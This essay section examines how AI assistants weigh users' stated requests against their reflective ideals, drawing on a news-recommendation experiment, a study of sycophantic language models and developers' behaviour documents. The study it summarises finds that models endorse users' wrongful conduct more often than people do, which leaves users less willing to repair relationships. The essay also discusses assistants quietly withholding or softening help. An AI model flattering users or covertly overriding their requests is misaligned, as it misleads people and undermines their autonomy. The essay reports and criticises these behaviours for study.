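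### Preferences that people endorse on reflection

Another rule is to serve the preferences a person would endorse after thinking them through. Sunstein defends a similar rule. He argues that "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose, can counter poor information and bias while preserving autonomy and respecting dignity. The user remains free to choose something else.

The best evidence for this approach comes from an experiment with news articles. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first showed 898 people social media posts of 52 articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models on the answers to predict both preferences for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

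In the main experiment, 6,488 new people chose which of the 42 articles they would read now and which they would save for later. They never stated their ideals, so the models had to infer them. Each person then received a recommendation that was based on their predicted actual preferences, based on their predicted ideal preferences or picked at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of prediction led to different articles. For example, the model of ideals was more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a paternity scandal, and the model of actual preferences did the opposite.

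| | Article chosen for actual preferences | Article chosen for ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

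All rows except the first show averages on a seven-point scale. Readers given articles chosen for their ideals enjoyed them less than the other group enjoyed theirs, but felt better off for having read them and would have paid about 19% more for the service. The gain in feeling better off was moderate. If one reader were drawn at random from each group, the reader given articles chosen for their ideals would feel better off than the other about 60% of the time, assuming roughly bell-shaped ratings.

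However, 60% of the people offered an article based on what they ideally wanted to read preferred the alternative, an article picked at random from the ten. The researchers then had everyone read the recommended article and found no sign that the results depended on whether people had chosen it. But an agent outside a laboratory can't make its user read what it recommends. The experiment also measured how people felt after a single article, and some may have reported feeling better off because they think financial advice ought to have that effect.

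The result supports having agents learn from what people say they ideally want, as well as from what they click on. The ideal-preference articles would have scored lower if judged by engagement alone, as in Coco's training. But no participant asked for the scandal and received finance tips instead. The experiment therefore supports offering help that fits someone's ideals when they haven't asked for anything in particular, but it doesn't show that an agent should replace what they did ask for.

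### When the assistant changes the user's judgement

If an assistant has shaped how a user reflects on a preference, the user's endorsement of that preference is a poor check on the assistant. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that people's preferences and values change along with their relationships with AI, so developers should not treat them as fixed. They propose studying whether such a relationship supports or undermines a person's autonomy, competence and relatedness (roughly, connection with other people).

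This list helps with the cooking case because cooking with friends plausibly serves relatedness, whereas an agent optimizing for productivity might count it only as lost time. But the list does not rank the three needs. If the participant's research suffers, his competence may suffer too, and someone still has to decide how much that matters.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an AI can influence someone's judgement. The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum's members had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in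 51% of cases.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with an endorsing or a disapproving model. The table shows how much the endorsing replies raised or lowered average ratings on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving ones.

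| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

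Participants' letters to the other person showed a similar effect. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsing one. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to people's judgement of the conflict, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a person instead of an AI.

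The "dependence" in the paper's title means greater trust and a stated intention to return. Cheng and colleagues did not track whether anyone came back. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of flattery making people more stubborn from that of disapproval making them less so. The team found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so if a user asks an agent to draft an angry message and it complies without comment, the user may think the agent agrees.

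The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. An agent could reasonably raise that point of view before sending the angry message, but the results don't show that it should refuse to send the message or soften it without telling the user.

They also make user ratings harder to trust. Khambatta and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to articles that matched their ideals, but Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred advice that left them less willing to repair a relationship. In the second study, the advice may have changed the judgement people used to rate it. A developer could reduce this problem by recording what a user wants before the assistant gives its opinion, then checking the results against something other than satisfaction. For the student, that could be whether she can solve a similar problem without help.

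Some critics object to choice engines even when nobody is flattering or manipulating the user. Sunstein warns about self-interested designers and biased AI, but Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the greatest danger comes from choice engines working well. If a machine reliably chooses well for people, they may get less practice at choosing for themselves. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that AI should help people seek the truth and make their own judgements, instead of arranging their choices for them. An assistant built that way would ask the participant what he thought about his evenings, without first working out an answer for him.

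### Raising a concern without acting on it

As a compromise, the assistant can tell the user about a possible conflict and then do what the user decides. This lets the user correct a wrong inference before the assistant acts on it. The cooking participant made such a correction when he accepted the description but rejected the judgement.

But his case also provides the best objection, because a single statement made him question how he lived, even though nobody had touched his calendar. Zhao and colleagues point out that AI systems often sound authoritative, which hides the subjective judgements in their output. A less confident person might simply have cooked less. The software could also make matters worse by applying a stored insight to one task after another.

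An assistant could lower this risk by raising a concern once, as a question. It might mention that he has cooked on three evenings this week and has a draft due on Friday, then ask whether that is a problem. If he says no, it should store the answer and not raise the subject again until something changes.

Proactive assistants also make it hard to separate raising a concern from acting on it. When DAWN proposes scheduled work sessions instead of an outline, it has already favoured one view of what the user needs, even though the user can decline. Zhao and colleagues suggest that users could edit the proposals, or give DAWN an initial idea to refine with its insights. Starting from the user's idea seems safer, because the user sets the direction before seeing DAWN's recommendations.

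### What developers have written down

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and is used in training them. It distinguishes a user's immediate request from the goal behind it. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to do it the user's way.

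In its guidance on wellbeing, the constitution treats relying on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in writing it. Askell and colleagues treat the situation differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in the person's interest. They also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

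These rules leave a lot to the model's judgement. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to strict rules because it can adapt to new situations, but they accept that it makes behaviour less predictable. They also acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a formal framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely.

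In September, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) for public consultation. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is mainly about keeping people in control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and is meant to guide the company's models from 2027.

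### A student who wants to learn

Suppose a student has told her assistant that she wants to learn how sorting algorithms work. The night before her assignment on them is due, she asks for the finished answers. This case is easier than the cooking one because she has stated both wishes, so the assistant doesn't have to infer a motive.

Anthropic's rules would probably lead to different responses depending on what Claude knows:

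| What Claude knows | Likely response |
|---|---|
| She asks for finished answers and has said nothing about learning | Provide them, unless something suggests that she is cheating or would be worse off |
| She has said that she wants to learn | Mention the conflict and offer to work through the problems with her |
| Her past behaviour suggests that she wants to learn, but she has never said so | Ask what kind of help she wants |
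| She has heard the concern and repeats her request | Probably provide the answers, with the same exception for cheating |

The last row is the least certain. Under the constitution, Claude should respect a user's decisions, which favours giving her the answers, but there is an exception for people who want to improve. Her right to decide about her own learning seems to matter more here, because Claude has already given her the information she needs to choose. But if her course forbids AI-written work, her decision also affects her teacher and the other students.

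Claude shouldn't quietly give her a worse answer. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, a commentary, sums up one of Anthropic's rules as being transparent about holding back. If Claude provides only hints, it should tell her so. A school that builds a tutoring service on Claude can also restrict it to hints and prevent students from changing that setting. The school would then have decided how students may use the service, so Claude would not have to guess what was good for each of them.

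The general aims OpenAI describes can support either choice. Following instructions favours giving her the answers tonight, but her wish to learn could also count as an instruction. Respecting her freedom means letting her choose, which is a good reason to ask her.

Microsoft's stated aim concerns people's control over superintelligence. Applied to a single user, that principle would give her the final say, so an assistant should not withhold the answers to force her to study. But it wouldn't settle whether tonight's request cancels her earlier goal. The assistant can ask her, and she can answer in a sentence.

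If the agent can use her calendar, it could also offer to reserve time for learning, whether or not it provides tonight's answers. That time may not make up for the practice she would miss by getting the answers, and the agent should ask before changing anything, because she might already spend those hours with her friends. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that reserves calendar time in this way for a student who loves learning but has too many commitments.
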